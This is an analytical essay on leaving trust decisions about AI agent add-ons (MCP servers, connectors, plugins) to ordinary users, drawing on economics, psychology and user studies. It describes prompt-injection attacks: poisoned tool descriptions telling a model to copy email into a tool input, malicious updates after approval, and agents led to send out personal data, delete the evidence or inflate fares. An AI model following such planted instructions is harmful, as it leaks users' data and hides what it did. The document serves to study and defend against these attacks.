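# Leaving trust decisions about AI agent add-ons to ordinary users

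## How agent add-ons work and when the user is asked to trust them

An AI agent is a language model set up to take actions as well as write answers. It can search a mailbox, change a calendar entry or run a command on a computer, and it chooses these steps itself based on the user's request. People use an agent through a program called the host, such as a chatbot in a browser, a desktop app or a coding tool. Outside developers write add-ons that give the agent further abilities. Host makers review some add-ons but not others, and either way much of the decision falls to the user, who has to judge whether to trust the add-on and then whether to let the agent use it for a particular action. Most users have no training in security, and how well they can make these decisions depends first on what they can see at the time.

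The products use several names for add-ons, and the names overlap. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an AI application through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced in November 2024. Despite the word "server", the program may run on the user's own laptop. A tool is a single function the model can call, like looking up a forecast or sending a message. A connector is Anthropic's name for a link between Claude and an outside service; OpenAI's help page *Plugins in ChatGPT* calls the same kind of link an app. OpenAI's *Plugin architecture*, a guide for developers, describes a skill as a folder containing a file of written instructions for the model, sometimes with scripts and templates. A plugin is the package people install from ChatGPT's directory, and it can hold skills, an MCP server or both.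 One click on "Install" can therefore give the model new instructions and connect it to someone else's computers.

### A weather server beside a mailbox

A user whose assistant can already read their email might also want it to give weather forecasts. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the chapter of the MCP specification on how models call functions, uses a suitable tool as its example. The tool is named get_weather, is described as "Get current weather information for a location", and takes one input, a city name or zip code. Once the user connects the server that provides the tool, the host requests the server's list of tools and gets back their names, descriptions and input formats. These go into the model's context, the text the model works from, alongside the user's own messages. When the user asks about the weather in New York, the model selects get_weather and fills in "New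 York", the host sends the request, and the server returns a line of text (72°F, partly cloudy) that the model turns into an answer.

In that short exchange, the model twice reads text that a stranger wrote, first the tool description and then the result. Language models do not reliably separate information they should use from instructions they should follow. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in content the agent will read, so that the agent follows them instead of the user's. Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* describes how a security researcher used a malicious calendar invitation to make a chatbot disclose emails through its Google Calendar and Gmail connectors, both of which worked as designed.

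A poisoned tool description is a prompt injection that the add-on's own publisher has planted. After its harmless first sentence, the description of get_weather might instruct the model to find a recent email and copy its text into the location field. The weather server can't read the mailbox itself, but the model can, and whatever the model writes in the field goes to the server's operator. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a May 2026 guidance document from the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, describes a demonstration of such an attack by researchers. A malicious server connected alongside a trusted WhatsApp add-on used its tool descriptions to make the host expose the user's messages without notice or approval.

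The same demonstration included a harmful update to an add-on the user had already accepted. The server showed a benign instruction at installation and switched to the malicious one after its second use, so a user who read the full instruction at installation would have found nothing wrong.

### Choosing the add-on

The user first sees the weather server as a name, an icon and a short description in a directory, or as a web address that someone has posted. Names are weak evidence because the Model Context Protocol does not require them to be unique, so two unrelated publishers can both offer "Weather". Directories also add labels. Anthropic marks some connectors as Verified. It uses Community for those it has screened but not examined in depth, and Custom for those the user adds by address. It says that even verification "isn't a security audit".

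The Custom label does not always appear. According to Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP*, a custom connector whose address is on the same domain as a listed service appears under that service's name and branding. The user then sees a familiar brand on a connection that Anthropic has not reviewed. Anthropic's example is a Workato workspace, where a customer's own server is on the Workato domain.

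At this stage the user cannot see a remote server's source code or how its operator handles data, and often sees only part of the tool descriptions. In ChatGPT, the user also accepts the risk before learning what the tools are. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* has the user enter the address, set up the sign-in, tick a box under a risk warning and create the plugin, and only then review the tools that ChatGPT has discovered on the server.

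### Running the install command or granting account access

If the weather server runs locally, the user may be given a command to start it. OpenAI's *Connect and test your plugin* includes a similar command, `npx @modelcontextprotocol/inspector@latest`, which downloads the newest version of a testing program from a public collection of software packages and runs it. Someone reading the command can see the package's name but not its code, and because `@latest` selects the newest version, the code may be different next week.

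Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that a malicious local server can already execute any code because the user has run it, and that the standard channel between host and local server "is not a sandbox", meaning it does not limit what the server can reach. Anthropic says that desktop extensions, its packaged form of local server, can reach only what the user can reach and transmit no data unless explicitly designed to. On a personal laptop, the first limit still allows access to documents, photographs and saved files of every kind. The second does not protect against a malicious extension, because its author can design it to send data.

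Some hosts used to run such commands after one click on a link, without displaying them. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) prohibits this, and now has final status in the MCP project as SEP-1024. A host that supports one-click installation must show the exact command in full, including all its arguments, and clearly warn that the operation may be dangerous. It must wait for the user to approve, for example by clicking a button, let the user cancel, and stop if the user does not consent.

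This closes a hole, since users can't refuse a command they never see. Delimarsky also expects the dialogue to make users "consciously review commands", which seems too hopeful. A host can make users click, but it can't make them review the command, let alone give them the knowledge to do so. Delimarsky nearly concedes this in the proposal's list of remaining risks, which includes that users may approve malicious commands despite the warning and that skilled attackers may write commands that look legitimate. The proposal recommends sandboxing and signatures as further layers but doesn't require either.

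To add a remote server, the user enters an address instead of running a command. If the service needs an account, the user signs in through OAuth, a standard that lets a person grant one service access to an account at another without handing over the password. The sign-in screen lists the permissions requested, and a layperson can sometimes judge these well. For example, anyone would have reason to stop if a weather server requested access to a Google account. Anthropic advises users to refuse permissions that seem unnecessary.

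The email connector is a harder case because broad access seems natural for it. In OpenAI's older built-in Gmail connector, even the tools that only search or read mail need a permission called gmail.modify. The NSA found the same lack of fine control in the GitHub add-on for managing code, where a user's blanket grant could let tools read private projects and publish their contents in public ones. A careful user can refuse such a grant, but then has to go without the add-on. OpenAI notes that once data is sent to a remote server, that server's retention policy governs it. The user can read the policy but can't check whether the operator follows it.

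### Approving single actions

Once the server is connected, the host may show a permission prompt, a dialogue in which the user allows or denies one action or one grant of access. The user sees more at this stage than at any other. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, a setting for people who build and test add-ons, the user can expand each call and read its full input and output. The input to the ordinary weather call contains "New York". If a poisoned description had succeeded, the same field would contain part of somebody's email, and an attentive person could notice it without knowing anything about software. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends showing inputs before each call to prevent data from leaking out. The user still cannot see what the server does with the input afterwards.

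Users do not always see an approval prompt. They can turn it off with Claude's "Allow always" button, and ChatGPT's developer mode can remember an approval for the rest of a conversation. Privacy International, a campaigning organisation, compares the temptation to do this with cookie banners, which have made people used to clicking through anything that interrupts a task. In Claude's Research feature, which works through hundreds of sources, the model can call connector tools "automatically without further approval", and Anthropic advises users to disable any tools that can make changes before starting Research.

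A less visible gap is in how a host decides which actions need a prompt. In developer mode, OpenAI requires confirmation by default for write actions, which change something, but it identifies read-only tools by a marker that the server itself supplies. A dishonest weather server could put that marker on any of its tools. The Model Context Protocol rules require hosts to treat such markers as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The host still needs a basis for trusting the server, and if the user added it by hand, there may be little to go on beyond the user's decision to add it.

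Read-only tools can also do harm. OpenAI gives the example of a web page containing instructions for a model to look up a customer in a company's records and put the customer's email address in a URL. Fetching that URL discloses the customer's details, even though the records tool is read-only.

### Accepting later updates

Users make no decision about many updates. The Model Context Protocol allows a server's list of tools to change over time, and the server notifies the host's software of changes. The NSA reports that a server the user has already approved can often gain new capabilities or reach new data without fresh approval, and that users often do not hear of it. In discussing careless deployment, the NSA also warns that someone might deploy a simple weather server without restrictions and later repurpose it to process sensitive data, such as information about users at the location.

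OpenAI offers organisations a partial remedy. After an administrator approves a server for a ChatGPT workspace, OpenAI keeps a "frozen" snapshot of its tools and their inputs, and later changes, including new tools, wait until an administrator reviews them. The snapshot cannot freeze the program behind a tool when that program runs on the publisher's machines. OpenAI lists the freedom to update a server's behaviour independently as an advantage of building one. A weather server could keep the same tool and input but begin to store every location it receives.

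Anthropic advises individuals to "monitor" for unexpected changes in tool behaviour, but it's hard to see how they would do this. For example, a weather server that starts passing its inputs to a third party still returns the same forecast as before.

### Three questions in one

To answer "Do you trust this server?", a user has to judge, among other things, whether the publisher is honest and whether the software is safe. The user might judge honesty from the publisher's reputation, if the name on the listing really belongs to that publisher. But an honest publisher can still release unsafe software. MCP Inspector, the testing program in the install command above, is a legitimate tool for developers, but the NSA lists a flaw in versions before 0.14.1 that let attackers run code on the user's machine. Finding such a flaw takes someone who can read the code.

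The third question is whether the action fits the user's purpose. It comes up with every call, and the answer can be no even when the publisher is honest and the software is sound, as the calendar invitation showed. It is the only one of the three questions that the user knows the most about, because only the user knows whether they meant to send that email.

The products tend to treat a user's answer to one trust question as an answer to the others. Anthropic tells users to click "Allow always" only for a server and tool they trust to run unsupervised, so users form an opinion of the publisher once instead of judging each later action.

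### What the rules and notices assign to the user

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification lists consent first among its security principles. According to its overview, users "must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations", and hosts must obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool. The first rule was already in the November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and MCP's *Key Changes* for the 28 July 2026 revision lists no change to it.

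These rules are less binding than they appear. The specification treats words like "must" as binding only when they are capitalised, and the consent principles use them in lower case. The capitalised instruction in the July 2026 text is that there "SHOULD" always be a human in the loop who can deny a tool call, but "SHOULD" allows exceptions for good reason. The maintainers add in the overview that the protocol cannot enforce the principles. A host can at least record consent, but the specification also calls for users to understand, and it contains no test of whether they do.

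Anthropic and OpenAI both leave users to judge which servers to trust. Anthropic tells people who add an unreviewed connector to connect only to servers from trusted organisations, check the permissions requested, stay aware of prompt injection, and watch what Claude does. OpenAI tells customers to connect only servers they trust and makes them responsible for vetting third-party apps. Most of this advice is circular, because users must already know which servers deserve trust in order to follow it. One instruction, from OpenAI's guide for developers, is concrete enough for a layperson to follow. It recommends using the server that a service hosts itself, such as Stripe's at Stripe's own address, over a copy that a third party runs. That works for a payment company with a well-known domain, but a weather forecast may have no obvious official source.

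Anthropic and OpenAI differ in which users they let decide whether to trust an add-on. Anthropic allows custom connectors on every plan, though free users can add only one. According to its help page, OpenAI offers full support, including actions that change things, only in Business, Enterprise and Edu workspaces, where administrators control who may add servers. Individual Pro subscribers get read access only. However, an administrator at a small firm may know no more about security than a Pro subscriber does.

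In an earlier copy of its testing guide, OpenAI required users to turn on developer mode in their settings before they could add a server. OpenAI no longer requires this in the current plugin settings, where users instead tick "I understand and want to continue" under a risk warning for each server. Showing a warning each time is better than relying on a switch that people set once and forget. But on a page it still publishes, OpenAI describes developer mode as "powerful but dangerous" and "intended for developers who understand how to safely configure and test apps". Anyone whose plan and workspace permit it can now tick the box, whether or not they are developers with that understanding.

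## What theory predicts about users as judges of software

A user can tick the box under a risk warning in a second, but checking whether the server is safe takes far longer, and users who skip the check usually come to no harm. Whether skipping it is a mistake depends on how much effort it takes and how much harm it prevents. Much of the reasoning about this predates AI agents and comes from economics, law and psychology.

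### The price of being careful

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who ignore security advice are often behaving sensibly. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, pointed out that advice costs time for everyone who follows it, while it helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims. Suppose that an attack does each victim a harm H, and that following the advice lowers a person's yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δp. The advice is worth following only if

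cost of the effort < Δp × H

If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours clearing up, the average loss is six minutes per user a year, or just under one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow takes more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack. For phishing, Herley used an estimate that 0.37% of users fell victim each year, which at ten hours each comes to 2.22 minutes per user. Someone who spent a minute a day reading web addresses to spot fake sites would spend 365 minutes a year, 164 times as much.

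Anthropic's advice to monitor connectors for unexpected changes in tool behaviour does badly on this test because monitoring is a continuing task. With the 1% and ten-hour figures, it would be worth at most one second of the user's time a day. Checking an add-on once, before installing it, does better because the user makes the effort once and keeps the benefit.

The result depends heavily on H, the harm measured in hours. Herley could treat the harm as mostly lost time because American banks refunded nearly all stolen money, and federal rules capped liability at $50 for customers who reported the loss within two days. A refund can't undo the leak of someone's mailbox. If the harm were 1,000 hours instead of ten, the time budget would rise to more than a minute and a half a day, and some monitoring might be worth it.

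Herley also suggested that users understand the risks better than experts do. That seems plausible for common, visible harms, because people learn from what happens to them and their friends. It is much less plausible for an add-on that quietly copies email, since its victims may never find out. He acknowledged that there was barely any data on how often attacks succeed, and noted that his paper was not meant to encourage people to ignore security advice. His more lasting point is that demands on people's attention are a burden. Corren, a legal scholar, has since asked regulators to count the burden of consent on individuals, as they routinely count the burden of regulation on firms.

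### When buyers cannot see quality

Users' difficulty in judging add-ons also affects what publishers have reason to offer. Akerlof (1970) showed how in *The Market for "Lemons"*, using the example of second-hand cars. An owner knows whether a car is bad, a "lemon" in American slang, but a buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price.

In his model, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so both could gain from the sale of any car. But at a price p, only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell. The average quality on offer is p/2, which a buyer values at 0.75p. Buyers won't pay p for a car they expect to be worth 0.75p to them, and the same holds at any lower price, so no cars are sold.

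Much the same incentive applies to add-ons. A publisher who pays for a security audit of a weather server bears the whole cost, but if users can't tell audited servers from unaudited ones, most of the benefit goes to the reputation of weather servers in general. The careful publisher therefore gains little over careless competitors, and dishonest publishers can imitate both.

Akerlof's buyers know the average quality and stay away when it is too low. People choosing add-ons are at a disadvantage by comparison, because they may have no idea of the average and could keep installing add-ons as quality falls.

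Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names, chains and licences as institutions that counter the problem. A brand works partly because customers can stop buying from it when they notice they have been cheated. Users of a weather server that secretly stores their locations would not notice. For defects like this, an outside check or a guarantee should work better than reputation among users.

### Too many decisions, taken one at a time

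*Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (Solove, 2013) examined what happens when such choices multiply. Solove, a law professor, used "privacy self-management" for the legal approach that gives people rights over their data and leaves them to weigh the benefits and drawbacks themselves. He thought this approach was necessary but relied on too heavily. Too many organisations collect data for a person to deal with each one separately. Many harms also arise only when someone combines data that different organisations gathered over time, so each consent can look harmless by itself.

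Even experts can struggle to judge whether to trust an organisation with their data. Solove (2024), who has studied privacy for more than 25 years, wrote in *Murky Consent* that his own decisions were based on "a wild guess". To judge a single organisation, he would need to question its engineers, read its data transfer agreements and review its security safeguards, among other things. He also cited a 2008 estimate by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor that reading privacy notices would take a person about 201 hours a year. People who face this many requests consider each one less. This consent fatigue is a form of habituation, which also affects how people respond to permission prompts.

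Solove limited his argument to privacy, and only part of it applies to add-ons. Someone with 20 add-ons has made 20 decisions to install, which is manageable, though they may have to approve far more individual actions. His point about combinations applies fully. The poisoned weather server could steal email only because the user had also connected a mailbox. Twenty add-ons make 190 possible pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2), but the user decides on each add-on separately.

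### Rare threats are easier to miss

Even a user who considers every request carefully has to watch for something that rarely appears. People miss a target more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In the experiment that established the effect, published by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

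Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, which is how well people can tell a target from everything else (0.13 on a standardised scale), but it had a very large effect on the criterion, which is how much evidence they want before they report one (1.80). People became less willing to say that a target was there, and professional searchers did no better in this respect than novices. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and notes that it occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* offers a rival explanation, that people's attention drifts when they search for rare targets.

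The experiment closest to the add-on case used email. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) set up a simulated office job and gave participants 300 emails to handle, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were most likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock called the consequence a "prevalence paradox", meaning that the more attacks a filter removes, the more likely a person is to miss those that remain. The experiment was small, with 33 participants, all students, according to the security company Kaspersky. At the 1% rate, each would have seen only three attacks.

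It is hard to know how large the effect would be for add-ons. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right, but people who install add-ons seldom find that out. The smaller studies also tended to report more extreme results, a possible sign of publication bias. But most of the experiments set prevalence between 2% and 5%, and real threats may be much rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

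In all these tasks, the target was somewhere on the screen, but a remote server's code is not shown to users. That missing information already limits their detection rate, and the prevalence effect can only lower it further.

### The case for leaving the decision to the user

Akerlof similarly observed that chain restaurants by the highway serve a better hamburger than the average local restaurant, which suits travellers, but that a local customer who knows the area can usually find a place he prefers. Most users of add-ons know their own purposes, as locals know their area, but like travellers they lack the knowledge to judge the code.

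Whether a disclosure is acceptable also depends on its context. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) applied her theory of contextual integrity, in which the norms of a context determine whether a flow of information is appropriate. These norms cover who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind it is, and the conditions under which it is shared. Patients accept that a doctor may share their records with a specialist, but would be shocked to learn that the doctor had sold those records to a marketing company. If she is right, inspecting an add-on in advance cannot settle whether every use of it is acceptable.

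In *People want reassurance when making privacy-related decisions*, Kulyk, Renaud and Costica (2023) found this pattern when they asked 217 people about sharing data from a health-tracking app. Participants could judge the purpose of sharing. About 70% said that their doctor being able to get a report easily was a compelling reason to share, while 12% said the same of personalised advertising. They were much less sure about security. Only 36% knew that an eavesdropper on the network could not obtain the data, although the survey had just shown them an illustration of how encryption protects it.

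However, Nissenbaum wanted online services to follow norms that society has already developed for banks, doctors and libraries, rather than leave each user to judge alone. She also doubted that better notices would help, because people don't read a notice that covers every detail, and a short one omits the details that matter. Anyone designing a permission prompt faces the same problem. Patients sign consent forms for surgery without fully understanding the risks, and she argued that this works because they can rely on medical training, certification and oversight by other doctors, whereas people who consent online have no such safeguards.

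Solove criticises consent but would keep it. Some people knowingly trade their data for a discount, and he thinks respect for autonomy requires leaving them some freedom to choose, even badly. He also doubts that software could make these choices well, because the right amount of risk depends on what the person stands to gain. As a compromise, he would let consent authorise much less than it does now and would place legal duties on the companies that obtain it.

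A central judge may also have its own interests. Akerlof warned that institutions which vouch for quality can become concentrations of power "with ill consequences of their own". Nissenbaum recalled that Google's founders at first opposed advertising because it would give a search engine mixed incentives, but Google later came to depend on advertising. A company that runs an add-on directory might favour its own products, or prefer a large catalogue to a safe one. This risk is a good reason to have someone check the directory, but it doesn't make users any better at judging code.

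### A worked example with invented numbers

To illustrate how much protection an imperfect judge gives, suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of add-ons are malicious before anyone checks (the base rate, b). A user rejects 40% of the malicious add-ons (the detection rate, d) and 10% of the good ones (f).

Out of 1,000 add-ons, 10 are malicious, and the user rejects 4 of them and accepts 6. Of the 990 good ones, the user rejects 99 and accepts 891. So 6 of the 897 accepted add-ons are malicious, or about 0.67%, down from 1%. As a formula, the risk r per accepted add-on is

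r = b(1 − d) ÷ [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

If each add-on is an independent draw, the chance of at least one malicious add-on among n accepted ones is

1 − (1 − r)^n

For 20 add-ons, a user who accepts everything has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99^20) of accepting at least one harmful add-on. The user in the example has about a 13% chance. The table varies the detection rate and keeps the other numbers the same.

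| Malicious add-ons rejected (d) | Risk per accepted add-on (r) | Chance of at least one in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00% | 18% |
| 20% | 0.89% | 16% |
| 40% | 0.67% | 13% |
| 60% | 0.45% | 9% |
| 80% | 0.22% | 4% |
| 95% | 0.06% | 1% |

In the first row, the user rejects good and bad add-ons at the same rate, so the only protection comes from ending up with fewer add-ons. To bring the chance below 1%, the user would have to reject about 96% of the malicious ones.

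The user in the original example rejects 103 add-ons and is right about 4 of them. A user who checked those rejections would find that nearly all were mistaken, and might reasonably become more trusting. Signal detection theory can be used to estimate the effect. In its standard form, which assumes two normal curves of equal width, a user with the same sensitivity who rejected only 2% of good add-ons would catch about 15% of malicious ones, and the chance that at least one of 20 installed add-ons is malicious would go back up to 16%. A warier user who rejected 30% of good add-ons would catch about 69% of malicious ones and reduce that chance to between 8% and 9%, but would go without many useful tools.

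The same formula can be used to estimate how much the prevalence paradox matters. Suppose a store's screening cuts the base rate to 0.1%, and the user, who now sees malicious add-ons less often, catches only 20% of them. The risk per accepted add-on is then about 0.09%, far below the original 0.67%, so the screening is worth having even though it makes the user a worse judge. But with no user check the risk would be 0.1%, so the user's check now adds very little protection.

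We can also apply Herley's test to these numbers. The user's checking lowers the risk per accepted add-on by about a third of a percentage point. If a malicious add-on takes ten hours of its victim's time, that reduction is worth about two minutes of checking per installed add-on, and if the harm is equivalent to 1,000 hours, it is worth more than three hours. Subtracting the value of the good add-ons the user turned away would lower both figures.

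Theory can't supply the real values of b, d, f or H, and the answer depends heavily on them. The detection rate also varies with the type of attack. A user might reject almost every weather server that asks for access to a Google account, but almost none of those that turn malicious in a later update. Attackers can choose either method, so users who reliably catch the obvious one may still be unsafe.

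## Experiments on spotting a malicious add-on or a compromised agent

The worked example used a made-up detection rate of 40%. *Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) came closest to measuring a real one, although few of its participants were ordinary users.

### Twenty people and a mock directory

Song and colleagues built a mock MCP directory with 13 servers, each with a description, set-up instructions and downloadable source code. (They count 12 in their introduction, but 13 in the methods section and the participant instructions.) Four servers were malicious, and each used a different attack. One was a weather service that stole API keys, the codes that programs use as passwords. Another used a "puppet attack", which misuses a different server's trusted tool, as in the WhatsApp demonstration. A third used a "rug pull", or malicious update. The last had clean code but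 relied on an outside source containing hidden instructions.

The researchers first asked 20 participants to choose servers for a travel-planning agent, without mentioning any danger. Participants chose 3.15 servers on average, and 15 of the 20 (75%) chose at least one malicious server. Random picks would give a similar result, with a 71% chance of including at least one malicious server when picking three of the 13 and an 82% chance when picking four. Participants weren't picking at random, since they wanted servers that would help with a trip, but nothing in the result suggests that they avoided the malicious ones. The 75% also depends on the share of malicious servers in the directory, which was almost a third. If one server in 100 were malicious, three random picks would include one only about 3% of the time.

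Participants then learned that four of the 13 servers were malicious and tried to identify them. One person found all four, and eight (40%) found none. Together they made 23 of a possible 80 correct identifications (29%). Again, it is hard to say whether this beats guessing, because Song and colleagues don't report how many servers each person named. Participants caught 1.15 malicious servers on average, while naming four at random would catch 1.23, but they may have named fewer than four. The study also doesn't report how many harmless servers they wrongly flagged, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Nineteen of the 20 participants said they had little confidence in their answers.

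The test was in some ways easier than real life because participants knew how many malicious servers to look for and had the source code, which users of a remote server never see. Fourteen of them used the code as their main evidence. Even so, when the researchers revealed which servers were malicious and asked how the attacks worked, nobody explained all four, and only one person explained the rug pull. Participants with development and security experience tended to look for familiar warning signs in code, such as file access and outside connections, and paid less attention to text that a model would treat as instructions. Three people used language models to analyse the code. The models found suspicious functions in two of the attacks, but one participant reported that they treated the puppet attack's instructions as an ordinary tool description.

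In interviews, at least 14 participants said that star ratings, verified icons and similar signs would make them more trusting. Nine admitted that they stopped examining warnings and permission requests closely after the first few uses.

A study of 20 people can show that these attacks fool some technically trained users, but it can't provide a reliable rate for the public. The 95% confidence interval for the share who found no malicious servers runs from about 19% to 64%, and it applies only to people like the participants. The researchers recruited through university mailing lists and research institutes, then asked participants to suggest others. Eighteen of the 20 already knew something about MCP. The two participants with no experience in software or AI found no malicious servers, but two people are too few for an estimate.

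Song and colleagues expect typical users to do worse, because they rely more on descriptions. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) offers a plausible reason. A layperson who runs an install command may think of it as "connecting my agent to Slack" rather than running a stranger's code with their own credentials. They would then have no reason to inspect any code. This explanation is an argument about how people think and doesn't rest on measurements of their behavior.

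### Working with an agent that has turned

A user who chooses a bad add-on may still notice the problem once the agent starts to misbehave. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are You Sure?* with 303 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Most were under 35, 89% had a degree and 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs. The researchers built nine realistic tasks, each with its own AI agent, and gave each participant three. They used a short tutorial to encourage participants to concentrate on the task, as they would at work.

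In every task, the researchers had planted something that made the agent act against its user's interests. In the email task, a message from an attacker made the agent collect personal details from other emails, send them to the attacker and delete the evidence. Invisible text in a CV raised one job applicant's ranking. A secretary agent copied a note about recent heart surgery from a medical appointment into a flight booking. The travel task was closest to a malicious add-on, because a ride company's tool description contained a hidden instruction to add $10 to a competitor's fare.

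Li and colleagues give two main figures for how often participants noticed an attack, 8.6% and 2.7%. The 8.6% includes every "Yes" or "Unsure" answer to the question of whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable. The 2.7% includes only cases where the participant also described the attack correctly. Both figures cover only the people who saw a single disclaimer at the start. Across all three types of warning, the noticing rate was 14.1%.

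These percentages are almost certainly shares of tasks, although the paper presents them as shares of participants. For example, it gives a noticing rate of 6.8% for 69 technical professionals in the disclaimer group. No whole number of people out of 69 gives 6.8%, but 14 of the 207 tasks they completed does. Of the 303 participants, 85 (28%) noticed an attack. A user who works with a compromised agent for long enough is therefore more likely to notice something than the 8.6% figure suggests, though possibly only after several attacks have succeeded.

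Some of the attacks left little to notice. The only intended trace in the cover letter task was the German spelling "Universität" in place of "University", and users can't tell that a fare is inflated without checking it elsewhere. The low rates therefore reflect missing information as well as poor judgement. The experiment also had no group working with an uncompromised agent, so it can't show how often people would have reported something odd when nothing was wrong. The 8.6% matters more for safety than the 2.7%, since a user can refuse to send a strange letter without being able to explain prompt injection.

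From participants' comments, Li and colleagues drew six patterns of thinking that let attacks through:

- Task-focused tunnelling: people concentrate so hard on the job that they have no attention left for danger.
- Partial verification: they check the first few results and trust the rest.
- Utility override: they know about the risks but accept them because the agent is so useful.
- Transparency preference: they take a security warning as a sign of a well-made system and trust it more.
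- Algorithmic adherence: they assume that an agent that performs well must also be safe.
- Vigilance degradation: they check less after a run of good experiences.

Li and colleagues think these patterns reinforce each other until the user stops judging at all. That may be right, but a single session of about 40 minutes can't show such a decline, and they don't report how common each pattern was. Their evidence on self-assessment is firmer. Before the tasks, about three-quarters of participants said they often or always double-check AI output. They noticed attacks about as often as the rest (8.3% against 8.2%), and participants who were confident they could spot problems did no better than those who weren't.

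### Whether expertise helps

Security practitioners did better in the mock directory. In Song and colleagues' table of participants, the six people with a security role found 2.2 of the four malicious servers on average, while the other 14 found 0.7. General programming skill seems to have helped less, as the four developers without a security role averaged one. The groups are tiny, and one of the security practitioners found none of the malicious servers.

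Li and colleagues report an apparently opposite result, which they call the "Expert's Paradox". Technical professionals noticed fewer attacks than other participants under all three types of warning. The gap was widest in a programming task where the agent recommended a malicious software package. None of the professionals noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others. Li and colleagues suggest that experts judge the quality of what an agent produces and assume it is working honestly.

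The evidence for a paradox, in which experts notice fewer attacks than other people, is weak. The published percentages imply that technical professionals noticed about 44 of 357 attacks (12.3%) and everyone else about 84 of 552 (15.2%), a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence from a separate comparison by education is stronger, with noticing rates of 4.6% for people with a master's degree or doctorate and 10.7% for people with less education (p = 0.003). The safest conclusion is that technical skill and education gave no protection in this experiment, which is a problem for products that rely on developers to protect themselves.

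The two studies are compatible because they put experts in different situations. The practitioners in Song and colleagues' study knew that something was wrong, had the code in front of them and had no other task. The professionals in the other study were busy with a task and had little reason to be suspicious. Security knowledge probably helps people who are already looking for an attack, but people rarely have a reason to look for one when they are browsing an add-on directory or using a chat window.

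### Warnings that interrupt

To test whether a warning could supply that reason, Li and colleagues divided participants into three groups. The first saw a disclaimer at the start, which only 24% of them remembered. The second saw a small icon and warning beside every response. The third got a dialogue that interrupted them when the agent produced something suspicious and required them to acknowledge it. The noticing rate was 8.6% with the disclaimer, 20% with the constant warning and 25% with the dialogue. The share of attacks that people both noticed and described correctly apparently rose from 2.7% with the disclaimer to 17.2% with the dialogue.

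The alert helped much more in some tasks than in others.

| Task | What the agent did | Noticed with disclaimer | Noticed with alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Stopped searching and invented citations | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter | Wrote "Universität" for "University" | 6.3% | 40% |
| Travel | Added $10 to a competitor's fare | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | Sent out personal details and deleted the evidence | 9.3% | 15% |

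Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. Anyone can reread a letter or open a citation in seconds, but checking a fare means going to the other company, and checking an email agent means working out what it did and why. The results fit this explanation, although each figure for the alert is based on only about 20 people. The pattern is also discouraging, because the alert did little to expose the theft of personal details, which was among the most harmful attacks.

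Conflicting figures for group size further weaken the comparison between warnings. Li and colleagues say they randomly assigned participants to three groups of about 100, but their tables show groups of 183, 60 and 60, and only those sizes reproduce the overall rate of 14.1%. If the groups were that uneven, the people in them may have differed in other ways too.

Even if the gains are real, an alert of this kind works only if software has already recognised the output as suspicious. If software could do that reliably, it might be better to block the output, since people who saw the alert still missed three-quarters of the attacks. In the groups with reminders or alerts, those who missed the attack often trusted AI more afterwards. One participant said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

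### Training

Li and colleagues are more hopeful that practice can help. Among participants in the reminder and alert groups who had noticed an attack, over 90% said they would be more cautious with agents in future. The researchers therefore propose a "security flight simulator", where people can experience attacks safely and learn from them. But these answers came from people who had already noticed an attack, just after the experiment had shown them the danger, and the researchers did not test them again a month later.

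Research on phishing, in which attackers send deceptive emails to steal passwords or install malicious software, gives a better idea of whether such lessons change behaviour. Many employers send their staff simulated phishing emails and show training material to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial of this method at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. The trial covered 19,789 employees over eight months and used ten simulated phishing emails. The hospital assigned each employee to one of four types of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page if they clicked.

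Training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5%, which meant an average of about 17 fewer clicks for every 1,000 emails. The effect was statistically significant in a sample of almost 20,000 people (p < 0.001), but small compared with the differences between emails. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a fake password reset, while 31% clicked on a message about holiday policy. By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. Ho and colleagues also found no sign that employees who had recently completed the hospital's compulsory annual security course did better than those who had taken it long before.

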